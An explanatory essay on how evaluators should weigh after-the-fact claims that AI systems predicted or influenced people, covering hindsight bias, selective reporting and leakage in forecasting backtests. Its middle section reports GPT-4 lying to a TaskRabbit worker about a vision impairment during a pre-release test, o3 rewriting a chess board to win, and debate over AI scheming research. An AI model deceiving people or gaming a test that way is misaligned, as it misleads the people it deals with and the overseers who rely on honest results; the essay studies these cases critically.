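# Judging after-the-fact claims that an AI system predicted or shaped human behaviour

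## What these claims are and why one success is hard to interpret

An *after-the-fact claim* about artificial intelligence is a report, made once the outcome is known, that an AI system predicted or changed what people did. For example, someone says that a chatbot named the winner of an election, or that a bot talked strangers out of their opinions. Some of these claims are true. Evaluators are the people in companies, governments and research groups who judge what AI systems can do. They have to decide how much to believe these claims, usually from a single success, which is not enough to distinguish a skilled forecast from a lucky guess.

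On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The same day, a news article, Al Bawaba's *Which AI app was able to predict exact date of Israel-US attack* (2026), credited Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, with having "accurately predicted" the timing. Grok had named that date when The Jerusalem Post (2026) pressed four chatbots for an exact day. The other three eventually settled on dates in the first eight days of March, so anyone who hears only about Grok misses three wrong guesses.

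The other report concerns persuasion. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that shifts their view. According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), between 9% and 18% of the AI comments earned a delta, depending on the version of the system, against about 3% of human comments. The study lacks a fair human comparison. The researchers assigned posts at random among three versions of the AI, but not between AI and human commenters, so the two sets of comments may have differed in ways other than who wrote them.

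### Prediction claims and influence claims

The Grok story is a *prediction claim*, a claim that a system predicted what people would do, while the Reddit story is an *influence claim*, a claim that people acted differently because of the system. Good evidence for one kind of claim often doesn't support the other, so the two need different evidence.

To check a prediction claim, an evaluator needs a record of what the system forecast, when, and how confidently, along with its other forecasts from the same period. The evaluator does not need to show that the system affected events, since a prediction can be accurate without doing so, as with astronomers' predictions of eclipses. In the Iran case, The Jerusalem Post later cited an Israeli defence official who told Reuters that planners had set the launch date weeks in advance, so Grok's answer almost certainly did not affect it.

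An influence claim needs a comparison with the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the AI system, and a long list of accurate forecasts does not provide one. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, because the same person cannot both read a comment and not read it. Evaluators instead estimate it from similar people who never encountered the system, and the surest way to get similar people is to choose at random who encounters it.

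People easily slide from claiming to predict behaviour to claiming to shape it, especially when selling something. Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that gathered data on millions of US voters and became famous for its supposed power over elections. The UK's data protection regulator investigated it for years. The regulator's closing letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020) described models built mostly from off-the-shelf tools, and reported evidence that the firm's own staff were uneasy about some of their leaders' public statements on its impact and influence. Even if such a firm's models sort voters accurately, its adverts may not persuade any of them.

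### Some basic terms

Suppose a colleague says she can tell each morning whether the bus will be late, and cites as proof that she was right on four of the last five mornings.

The *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs in the relevant class of cases. If this bus is late on six mornings in ten, and each morning is independent of the others, then a person who knows nothing and says "late" every day will get at least four out of five right about a third of the time. Your colleague may have insight into buses, but getting four out of five right is weak evidence of it.

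It is weaker still if she has been guessing for months and has told you only about her best week. This is *selective reporting*, which means publishing successes without mentioning failures or other attempts. She need not be dishonest, since people remember the good weeks.

*Scoring* means marking every forecast, including the misses, under a rule that everyone accepted beforehand and that penalises a confident miss more than a hesitant one. A hit rate alone is not enough, because it depends on how hard the questions were. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of asking whether the sun will rise tomorrow, where even a perfect record is unimpressive.

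You could also give your colleague a list of dates from last year and ask which mornings the bus was late. This is a *backtest*, a test of a forecaster on questions whose answers already exist. It is quick, but she may remember some of those mornings. It is slower but better to have her write down before Monday which mornings she will forecast, how many minutes make a bus late, and how the two of you will add up the results. In research, this is called *preregistration*, which means making a public, dated record of a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis before the data exist.

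If she adds that the bus has been more punctual since she complained to the driver, she is now making an influence claim, and her forecasts are not evidence for or against it.

Real cases tend to involve several of these problems at once. Aaru is a startup that simulates voters and consumers with thousands of AI agents. Albergotti (2024), in *No people, no problem*, reported that its simulation of a Democratic primary in New York that June came within 371 votes of the result. The firm's model also had Kamala Harris narrowly winning the presidency that November, but she lost (Semafor, *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election*, 2024). Roytburg (2026), in *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients*, reported that Aaru had come within 2,000 votes of the result in a New York mayoral race, but did not mention the presidential forecast. By then, according to the polling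 newsletter Silver Bulletin, the firm had taken down its 2024 forecast page. Someone who read only the two New York stories would think the method had never failed.

Aaru's miss is also hard to interpret. Its cofounder Cameron Fink told Semafor that the race had been a coin flip and that the firm was within the margin of error, and he has a point. Three days before the election, Aaru gave Harris a 50.5% chance of winning and Silver Bulletin's model gave her 48.2%. These forecasts are nearly the same, but a simple tally would count Aaru's as wrong and Silver Bulletin's as right. By the same reasoning, a Harris victory would have been almost no evidence for Aaru's method, even if it had been reported as a success.

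Aaru also sells itself through backtests. Prospective clients hand over an old survey, and the firm reruns it on simulated people without seeing the result. In the example that Roytburg describes, the accounting firm EY had asked people whether they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died, and 82% said yes. Ned Koh, another of Aaru's three cofounders, puts the real figure at 20% to 30%. About 40% of the simulated respondents said yes, which is much closer to Koh's figure than the survey result was. But this is one question, and Aaru chose which one to talk about. Silver Bulletin discounted a joint report by Aaru and EY with similar comparisons because nobody had made a prediction ahead of time.

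### Hindsight bias

People tend to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. Because of this *hindsight bias*, evaluators can't reliably judge how hard an outcome was to foresee, so they still need documentation. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) attributes the bias to people not realising how much seeing an event has changed their understanding of the world.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted the paper as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They saw four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four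 other groups also read a sentence on how the war ended, but each group got a different ending, so three of the four got a false one. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

In one run of the Gurkha case, students who had heard no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had heard that the British won gave it 57%. False endings had a similar effect. Students who believed the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who had heard no ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in all of them students rated an ending as more likely if they had heard that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The less likely an ending had seemed beforehand, the more hearing about it multiplied the odds students gave it. This makes AI forecasts harder to judge,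 because the ones people report are often about surprising events.

Asking people to set the ending aside did not help much. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending, and the rise was still 9.2 points. In a third, he asked them to guess the answers of other students who had not heard the ending, and the rise was 8.7 points. So when an expert says after the event that "nobody could have seen this coming", or that everybody did, the outcome has already influenced that opinion.

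Hindsight can distort people's memory of their own predictions. Fischhoff also describes a study in which people estimated, just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, how likely various events on the trips were. Weeks or months later, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities to events they believed had not.

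The bias can make readers too sceptical of a claim about AI or too ready to believe it. A reader who knows the outcome may dismiss a good forecast as obvious, or may go back through a long chatbot transcript, pick out the one sentence that fits and forget the rest. The students showed a similar selectiveness when they rated how relevant each fact in the passage was. Those told of a British victory gave 5.8 out of 7 to a line about British officers learning caution after sharp reverses, while those told of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.1.

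The replication record for these experiments is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists three attempts. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found a clear effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, but two from 2024 and 2025 did not find it. Psychologists have reported the bias in many other settings, including medical diagnosis and labour disputes, so it is very likely real, but its size in any given case is hard to know. The practical advice does not depend much on the size. Writing a forecast down in advance takes almost no effort, and neither does asking a few people for their own estimates while the outcome is still open.

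### Who makes these claims, and why evaluators cannot ignore them

Most people who make an after-the-fact claim have some stake in it. Founders want investment. One told the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. The blogger believed him, and the claim may well be true. Vendors want customers, and some make false claims to get them. Two investment advisers agreed to pay $400,000 in total after the US securities regulator (SEC, 2024) found that they had told clients they were using AI in ways they were not. Journalists want stories, and researchers want publishable results. Litigants make influence claims when they argue in court that a chatbot led someone to do harm, and the company on the other side has a stake in arguing the opposite.

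The claims could still be true, and it would be a mistake to ignore them. Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs*, traced how doctors had discovered 18 important drug side effects and found that the first alert was almost always an anecdotal report. This is a reason to take anecdotes seriously, but not to assume they are correct. Venning started from side effects that turned out to be important, so the 18 cases don't show how many other reports were false alarms.

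Something similar happened with AI persuasion. In 2025, a sceptic could rightly have criticised the Reddit result for its weak human comparison, but would have been wrong to doubt that AI could out-persuade humans. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in four preregistered experiments that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans, including professional canvassers and champion debaters.

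Wrongly accepting or rejecting these reports can be harmful because they inform *capability evaluations*, the tests of what an AI system can do that companies and governments use when deciding about its release or use. Evaluators who believe a false claim may restrict a harmless product or help a vendor sell forecasts that are no better than guesses. If they dismiss a true one, a company may release a highly persuasive system with no safeguards against manipulation. How much evidence evaluators need depends on the decision they are making. One striking anecdote can justify a small test, but blocking a release requires far more evidence.

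## Establish exactly what was claimed and what the record shows

An after-the-fact claim usually reaches an evaluator as a story that leaves out details needed to judge whether it is true. The evaluator first needs to turn the story into a statement that could be proved false, then find the original record and see how much of the statement it supports.

### The claim checklist

Before weighing a claim, an evaluator should try to write down:

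- The exact words the system produced, copied from the original output, along with any hedges and alternatives around the sentence that people now quote.
- The date on which it produced them.
- The model and its version, since a company can change a model and keep the name.
- The prompts, and any help that people gave along the way. Grok named a date for the attack on Iran only after a journalist pressed it for an exact day, which is different from volunteering one.
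- The population, meaning which people the claim covers and over what period. "Voters" could mean everyone registered in a state or a few hundred people who answered a survey.
- The *resolution criteria*, the rules that say which outcomes make the forecast right or wrong.
- At least one outcome that would have counted as a miss. If nobody can name one, there is nothing to test.

It is fine to write "unknown" against an item and ask the person making the claim, but not to fill the gap with whatever makes the story work, which most retellings do.

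The last two items cause the most trouble. Suppose a chatbot wrote in January that "France will see significant unrest this spring", and in May someone posts the sentence next to a photograph of a burning barricade. A supporter could also have posted it after a general strike, a farmers' blockade, a riot over a police shooting, fighting after a football final, a wave of student occupations, a prison mutiny, violence in an overseas territory, or protests that brought down the government. If each of those eight events independently had a one in five chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. Unrest tends to come in clusters, which lowers the figure, but the forecast would still come true much more often than any single event on the list.

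An example of a forecast that could fail is "police will use tear gas at protests in Paris on at least five days between 1 March and 31 May, according to Agence France-Presse". It would be wrong if the agency reported fewer than five such days. Ideally the forecaster sets these rules beforehand. An evaluator can't repair a vague forecast afterwards, because anyone who writes the rules then already knows what happened. It sometimes helps to show the forecast to a few people who don't know the outcome and ask what would make it wrong. If their answers differ widely, the forecast is too vague to score.

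Researchers can be too generous in the same way. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) discusses a study of whether AI models cheat at chess against a strong program. OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games, which is plainly cheating. But the study's definition of a "hack" also covered unexpected moves, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, so an ordinary blunder could count as cheating.

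### Existence, rate and comparative claims

An *existence claim* is that something happened at least once, for example that an AI-written comment on r/ChangeMyView earned a delta. A *rate claim* is about how often something happens, such as the share of AI comments that earned a delta, and it requires a count of every attempt, including failures. A *comparative claim* is that something happens more often than with a named alternative, such as human commenters. It also requires a fair comparison, which the Reddit study lacked.

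Many exaggerations use evidence for an existence claim, that something happened at least once, to support a different kind of claim. "A chatbot lied to a worker" becomes "chatbots lie to people", which sounds like a rate. One success in one attempt is very weak evidence about a rate, because by the usual 95% standard it is compatible with any true rate from about 2.5% to 100%. It is even weaker if there were earlier, unreported attempts.

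Summerfield and colleagues distinguish what a system can do (its *capability*) from how inclined it is to do it (its *propensity*). One case can be enough to establish a capability, but establishing a propensity requires knowing how often the system does it.

Whether one case is enough also depends on whether luck could have produced it. One correct proof of an open theorem shows that an AI system can write such proofs, even if many attempts failed first. Other people can check each line, and nobody gets a hundred lines right by guessing. Working code is similar, because others can run it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, mentions scientific experiments that algorithms proposed and people dismissed as impossible, but that later proved sound. In cases like these, the main thing left to check is who did the work,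 since a person may have supplied the crucial step.

A correct forecast looks the same whether it came from skill or luck. Someone tossing a coin will get about half of all yes-or-no questions right. An exact date is harder to guess correctly, but if enough people ask chatbots for dates, somebody will get a correct one to report.

A claim that an AI system influenced someone can rest on coincidence. A man who changes his vote after talking to a chatbot might have changed it anyway. So many people now talk to chatbots that some will change their minds about something soon afterwards, whatever the chatbot wrote. Even a complete, genuine transcript may not show whether the conversation made any difference.

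### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known story of an AI system manipulating a person shows how much the checklist can change a claim. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described its safety testing in the "system card" included in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It had given early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, which tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. One obstacle to this is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

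The system card has a short excerpt from one test. The model messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. The worker asks, with a laughing reaction, whether the customer is a robot. "When prompted to reason out loud", the model writes that it should not reveal it is a robot and should make up an excuse. It tells the worker it has a vision impairment, and the worker provides the results.

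The story was popular with the press. Business Insider's *The latest version of ChatGPT told a TaskRabbit worker it was visually impaired* (2023) reported that GPT-4 had "tricked" the worker. In *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?*, a New York Times essay, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2024) wrote that GPT-4 "went on" TaskRabbit and contacted a worker, who "was duped". In Harari's view, the incident demonstrated that GPT-4 has the equivalent of a "theory of mind", an ability to work out how things look to someone else. The only human help he mentions is that the experimenters asked the model to reason out loud.

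ARC Evals, ARC's testing team, later published its own account, *The TaskRabbit example*, with a partly redacted transcript. The researchers had told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted to use 2Captcha (a paid CAPTCHA-solving service), and that its task was to hire a human to open an account there. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name (Mary Brown) and the details of a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browser, so a researcher followed its instructions for clicking and typing and described the resulting pages to it in text.

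From there, GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and proposed delegating it to another copy of itself. A researcher deleted this proposal and wrote instead that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model followed the hint, sent the worker a screenshot and entered the worker's answer. The site then showed a second puzzle.

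The worker asked about robots only at this point. GPT-4 gave its excuse, and the worker answered the second puzzle. The model left a five-star rating, a friendly review and a 10% tip before using the answer, and by then the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher did not want to press the worker any further and ended the test, so GPT-4 never logged in.

This record contradicts much of the popular story. The researchers came up with hiring a person, and one of them also thought of going back to the worker for the login puzzle. But the most famous part, the model's decision to make up an excuse, holds up, because ARC Evals mark only one line of its reasoning as written by a human, and it is a different line. Futurism wrongly reported that someone had prompted the model not to reveal that it was a robot, when those were the model's own words. Whether to call the lie "spontaneous" is partly a matter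 of taste. Nothing in the published transcript suggests that anyone told GPT-4 to lie, but it was already posing as Mary Brown when the worker questioned it, because the researchers had given it that name.

It is also unclear whether the lie accomplished anything. The worker had opened the account and answered one puzzle before hearing about any vision impairment, and might have answered the next one after a joke, an evasion or even the truth, since it was a paid job. ARC ran no version of the conversation without the lie. Dharna and colleagues describe the human help in detail, but still write that the lie convinced the worker and that the incident "proved" the model's competency for social manipulation. GPT-4 clearly did get a stranger to open a 2Captcha account for Mary Brown, but it did so by offering money, as TaskRabbit customers do.

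Some retellings also get the model version wrong. Business Insider put "the latest version of ChatGPT" in its headline, but ARC had tested only early versions of GPT-4 and did not have access to the one OpenAI released. The difference matters because in later tests the released model completed three tasks that the early one had not.

OpenAI was more careful than many of the people who quoted it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* states that ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own, and adds in a footnote that the system card's examples are cherry-picked. Harari mentions neither point. The AI Incident Database's *TaskRabbit worker* page lists the worker as harmed, and its one-sentence summary of the case leaves out the researchers' help. Still, OpenAI could have prevented much of the confusion by adding that the researchers had told the model to hire someone.

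ARC Evals helped the model when it got stuck on something that seemed trivial, because they wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. They stopped doing this in their later work. Evaluators who want to know whether a system might soon be dangerous may reasonably help it, provided that they report the help.

A defensible version of the claim would be: "In one test before GPT-4's release, researchers told an early version of the model to hire a person and helped it along the way. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model invented a false excuse." This is a fairly interesting claim about a single event. The published record doesn't include how often the model would lie if ARC repeated the conversation a hundred times, or how often another model would. The CAPTCHA part is also dated. *HLL* (2026), a benchmark of such puzzles, found that leading models could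 solve many of them without hiring anyone, though their success varied sharply with the type of puzzle.

### What the ape-language studies add

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, use the TaskRabbit story in a broader criticism of research on AI *scheming*, which means "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". They complain that much of the evidence is anecdotal, and that people who cite this case often omit the researcher's part in it. They also mistakenly write that the prompts and transcript are not public, so nobody can tell what hints the model received about lying. ARC published most of the transcript in 2023, though without the full wording of the opening prompt.

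They compare the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their own child and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and seemed to have invented a new phrase. Francine Patterson reported that Koko, a gorilla, had learned more than 1,000 signs and combined them to describe new objects. These results caused great excitement, and by 1978 Patterson claimed that language was no longer unique to humans.

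The researchers wrote down the most impressive signs but did not work out how often a fitting combination would turn up by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, began as an enthusiast who hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees in Africa. But he documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers and analysed the signs statistically. Watching the videos, he saw that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. A well-known utterance of 16 signs consisted mostly of "give", "orange", "me" and "eat" in various orders, as one might expect from an animal that had learned to keep signing until the food came. After Terrace published these results in 1979, funders withdrew from the field.

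The "water bird" and vision impairment episodes both happened and are both memorable, and in each case people drew large conclusions from a hand-picked example. ARC's researchers at least knew that they were helping the model, whereas Nim's trainers did not realise that they were prompting him. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers who report an anecdote also report how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances, and compare it with a control condition. They give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out, which could be cheating or an honest mistake, and only a pattern of calls would show which.

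They do not argue that AI scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models, and they think anecdotes are useful for illustrating possible harms. They accept that the comparison with chimpanzees fails in one respect, because AI abilities are growing fast. They also accept that publishing a rougher result early is sometimes right, because running every possible control might delay a study until it had lost much of its value. But they think researchers have leaned too far towards speed.

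Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who worked on several of the studies they criticise, wrote a friendly reply that accepts most of their point about anecdotes. He agrees that estimating how likely a model is to misbehave requires controls and repeatable measurements, since it is trivially easy to get a model to show a tendency by instructing it to. But he argues that a single demonstration can be good evidence that a model is capable of something, so long as the behaviour is too sophisticated to have come about by chance. He adds that people who don't look carefully can easily overrate how sophisticated the behaviour was.

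Hubinger's other defence concerns *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately search for failures. They are testing a universal claim, such as "the model always follows its developer's rules", so a single counterexample refutes it. He also thinks it is often unfair to blame researchers for what journalists do with their results, and guesses that nobody expected the CAPTCHA story to spread as it did. ARC Evals write that it received more attention than they anticipated.

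The two sides still disagree slightly about anecdotes, and more about other things, such as whether researchers should describe models as "pretending" or "understanding". On anecdotes, Summerfield and colleagues want replication even when the worry is a worst case, because a single episode may reflect a quirk of one conversation. They are right if the question is how large the risk is. But if OpenAI had promised that GPT-4 would never deny being a machine, one transcript of it doing so would have shown that the promise was broken, even if the episode was a quirk. It would also have justified a proper experiment.

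A single example can refute a claim that something never happens, but claims about forecasting and persuasion rarely take that form. Nobody argues that chatbots never guess right, or that people never change their minds after talking to one, so one correct guess or one changed mind doesn't refute anything.

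## Check that the prediction was made before the outcome was known

Many apparent forecasts came after the outcome they seem to predict. Sometimes a person wrote or edited the text afterwards. In other cases the text is authentic, but the outcome was already in the system's training data or on a web page it had accessed. Someone who asks a chatbot in 2026 how it would have called the 2024 US election will probably get the correct answer, because the result is in its training data.

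The deadline for a forecast is when the outcome becomes public, which may be later than the event. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) includes a question dated 1 July 2026 about British economic growth from April to June. The quarter was over, but the statistics office did not publish its estimate until 13 August, so an answer given on 1 July was still a forecast for anyone without early access to the figures.

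### What proves a date

The best proof is a dated copy kept by someone other than the forecaster, such as a printed newspaper article, a page saved by a web archive, or a forecasting tournament's record of the entry with the exact question and probability. An archived copy shows that the text was public on the day the archive saved it, so that is the date to check. For the Grok story, the best proof would be a copy of The Jerusalem Post's article archived before 28 February 2026.

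The date printed on a page is weaker evidence, because publishers often update articles without changing it. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a page that gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Many pages have no date. For *ForecastGym* (2026), Tao, Li and Fan saved search results on open questions in September 2026 and found a date on only 36.8% of the documents. Of those dates, 6.7% were later than the day of the download, typically because a match preview carried the date of the match.

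A screenshot is weak proof because anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser before taking one. A genuine screenshot can also leave out the date, the prompt, or a next paragraph in which the chatbot predicted the opposite. If someone posted the screenshot publicly before the event, the post's timestamp dates it. A forecaster who wanted to keep the prediction private could have left it with a third party or published a cryptographic commitment to it. If the only copy surfaced after the event, the evaluator should record the date as unverified, without concluding that someone faked it.

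### Leakage through training data

In a backtest, the forecast is openly made after the event. The developer tries to make the test fair by giving the system only information from before some past date. *Leakage* occurs when information about the outcome reaches a forecaster that isn't supposed to have it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens through training data, web searches and the questions themselves.

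A language model learns from text collected up to a *knowledge cutoff*, so testers usually ask it only about later events. But companies publish cutoffs to tell users how current a model is, not to guarantee that it contains nothing later. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, when President Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting, but when they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of 15 November. That date had become public only on 8 November. The model may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a possible meeting. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

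Some researchers have instead asked about older events and told the model to ignore what it knows, but models can't reliably do this. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models up to 477 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events. About 200 had resolved before the earliest model's cutoff and 276 after the latest. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

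The models did much better on the older questions, although these were not much easier. Human forecasters scored 0.232 on them and 0.243 on the newer ones. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 removed only 48% of their advantage on the older questions. Reading their written explanations did not help to catch the problem, because over 98% of the explanations made no reference to anything after the cutoff. The models trained to reason at length made the fewest such references but kept the largest advantage.

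Some of that advantage may be legitimate. Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that models know more about the period around their cutoff, and that their background knowledge then goes stale. Four of the five leading models they tested did better on older questions even when every question had resolved after the cutoff, so simply comparing accuracy before and after the cutoff is unreliable. But Li and colleagues also examined two models quarter by quarter, and each got abruptly worse at its own cutoff, which is harder to explain by gradual staleness.

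Leakage can matter even if a model only faintly remembers the outcome. Suppose that, without leakage, it would have given a 40% chance to an event that did happen. The error is 0.6, which adds a penalty of 0.36 to the Brier score before averaging. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls to 0.3 and the penalty to 0.09, a reduction of three quarters. In general, moving the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth removes *w*(2 − *w*) of the penalty. Zhang and Stadie also planted leaks by training two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, but with the outcomes deleted from one copy's set. Seeing one document that stated the outcome improved the score by about 0.01, and seeing 64 improved it by 0.063.

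### Leakage through search

Forecasting systems usually search the web, so a backtest also has to hide later pages from them. Many developers have relied on the search engine's own date filter to do this. El Lahib and colleagues tested these filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For each question, an AI model wrote 10 to 20 searches, and the researchers collected about 100 pages that Google listed as older than the day the question opened. They did the same with DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 of the questions. An AI model then graded each page from 0, if it contained nothing relevant from after that day, to 4, if it revealed the answer. Its grades matched human grades on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most of the rest differed by one grade.

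With Google's filter on, 71% of questions had at least one page with a major leak (a grade of 3 or 4), and 41% had a page that directly revealed the answer. For DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%.

The researchers then had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, forecast 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after its cutoff. It scored 0.242 with leak-free pages from Google, nearly the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with the pages graded 3 or 4. (The paper's abstract gives these scores as 0.24 and 0.10.) They chose only questions for which Google had returned a page containing the answer, so leakage would probably improve the score of an ordinary backtest by less. The same model also graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times.

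Three search results show how hard the leaks are to filter out. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the search returned a missile database first published in 2017 and updated since. It also returned an unchanged article from 2016, but the list of related stories beside it included a launch in December 2023. For a question about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, it returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and did not mention a war.

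Even with every updated page removed, search results could still hint at later events, because today's search engine ranks the old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with the results limited to before 2020, and an article about the Electoral College appeared near the top. Few people would have connected that date with the Electoral College before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan", limited to before December 2018, prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology.

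Newer tests have also found that date-filtered searches can reveal outcomes. Tao and colleagues saved results from several search services while questions were still open, then repeated some of the searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known. Even with a date filter, the results from one service, Exa, effectively stated the outcome for 92% of the questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.080 using those results and 0.224 using the results saved earlier.

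Leakage on this scale can produce a false claim of superhuman skill. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, includes a check on 150 questions from the betting exchange Polymarket. A model given only genuine old copies of web pages did as well as the market. When the pages were filtered only by publication date, the model appeared to beat the market by 0.052, a large margin.

### Leakage through the choice of questions

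A system can sometimes work out the answer just from knowing that it is in a backtest. For example, a backtest run in 2025 might include a reasonable question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. The answer must already be known for the question to be included, and it has to be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

Paleka and colleagues found test questions whose answers could be deduced from the fact that they had already resolved. One dataset contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. The answer had to be yes, since "no" could not have been confirmed until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another were trivial for similar reasons. They propose keeping only questions for which every possible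 answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

Questions written from later news reports can reveal the outcome. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this unless a body had been found there. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that dataset were similarly over-specific, though they acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. They trained a small language model from 2021 on questions of this kind and gave it no news. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

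### The "539" forecaster

One well-known claim had several of these problems. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) announced FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting bot built on GPT-4o. They called it superhuman because it did about as well as crowds of experienced forecasters, which generally beat individuals. Their evidence came from a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, where the bot was 87.7% accurate and the crowd 87.0%. They assumed that GPT-4o's training data included nothing from after October 2023, and they limited the bot's searches by date to exclude later articles.

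Critics soon tested both precautions. In the comments on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a LessWrong forum post about the bot, one reader searched Google for the announcement's own example, an Israeli attack on Iran before May 2024. The search was limited to before October 2023, but the first result was an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from April 2024. The reader later found that the bot's code checked when pages said they had last changed, but doubted that this was enough. Danny Halawi, another AI forecasting researcher, noticed that GPT-4o knew who had become Speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, an event that was also the subject of a Metaculus question.

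The scoring was uneven too. The bot's initial Brier score was 0.0999, slightly worse than the crowd's 0.0952. It beat the crowd, with a score of 0.0934, only after the team *recalibrated* it by adjusting all its probabilities with a formula to correct for habitual over- or underconfidence. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* suggests asking whether the bot would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had also been recalibrated. The question is fair, though FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and declared its conflict of interest.

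Halawi then ran the team's code on 324 other questions that had all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, which puts the bot about halfway between the crowd and someone who always answers 50%. One commenter wanted a second person to check this result before trusting it, and it doesn't show how much leakage had contributed to the original score. But on these new questions, the bot fell well short of the claim that it could match the crowd. Metaculus offered to cover the bot's running costs if anyone wanted to enter it in a live tournament. GPT-4o is now long out of date, so these results don't show what current systems can do.

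### When a backtest is still useful

Backtests can still be useful despite these problems, because they can be made much stricter and because a live test can take months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. One commenter on the LessWrong post therefore went too far in calling all forecasting backtests "dead on arrival" because of problems like these.

FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* describes saving 10,000 to 20,000 web pages for each question while it is still open, then later letting the system search only those pages. Wang and colleagues built an archive of about 20 million news pages, all captured before the forecast date. They added live web pages screened by a separate AI model, which checked only whether each page's text was public by the forecast date. This model was not shown the question or the answer, and it withheld 16% of the pages.

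Zhang and Stadie argue that backtests need a trustworthy reference, such as a similar model that cannot have seen the answers. Using such references, they found no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious, though their tests could have missed small amounts. They did find signs of leakage in GPT-5.5, whose advantage over earlier models' archived live forecasts dropped suddenly at its December 2025 cutoff.

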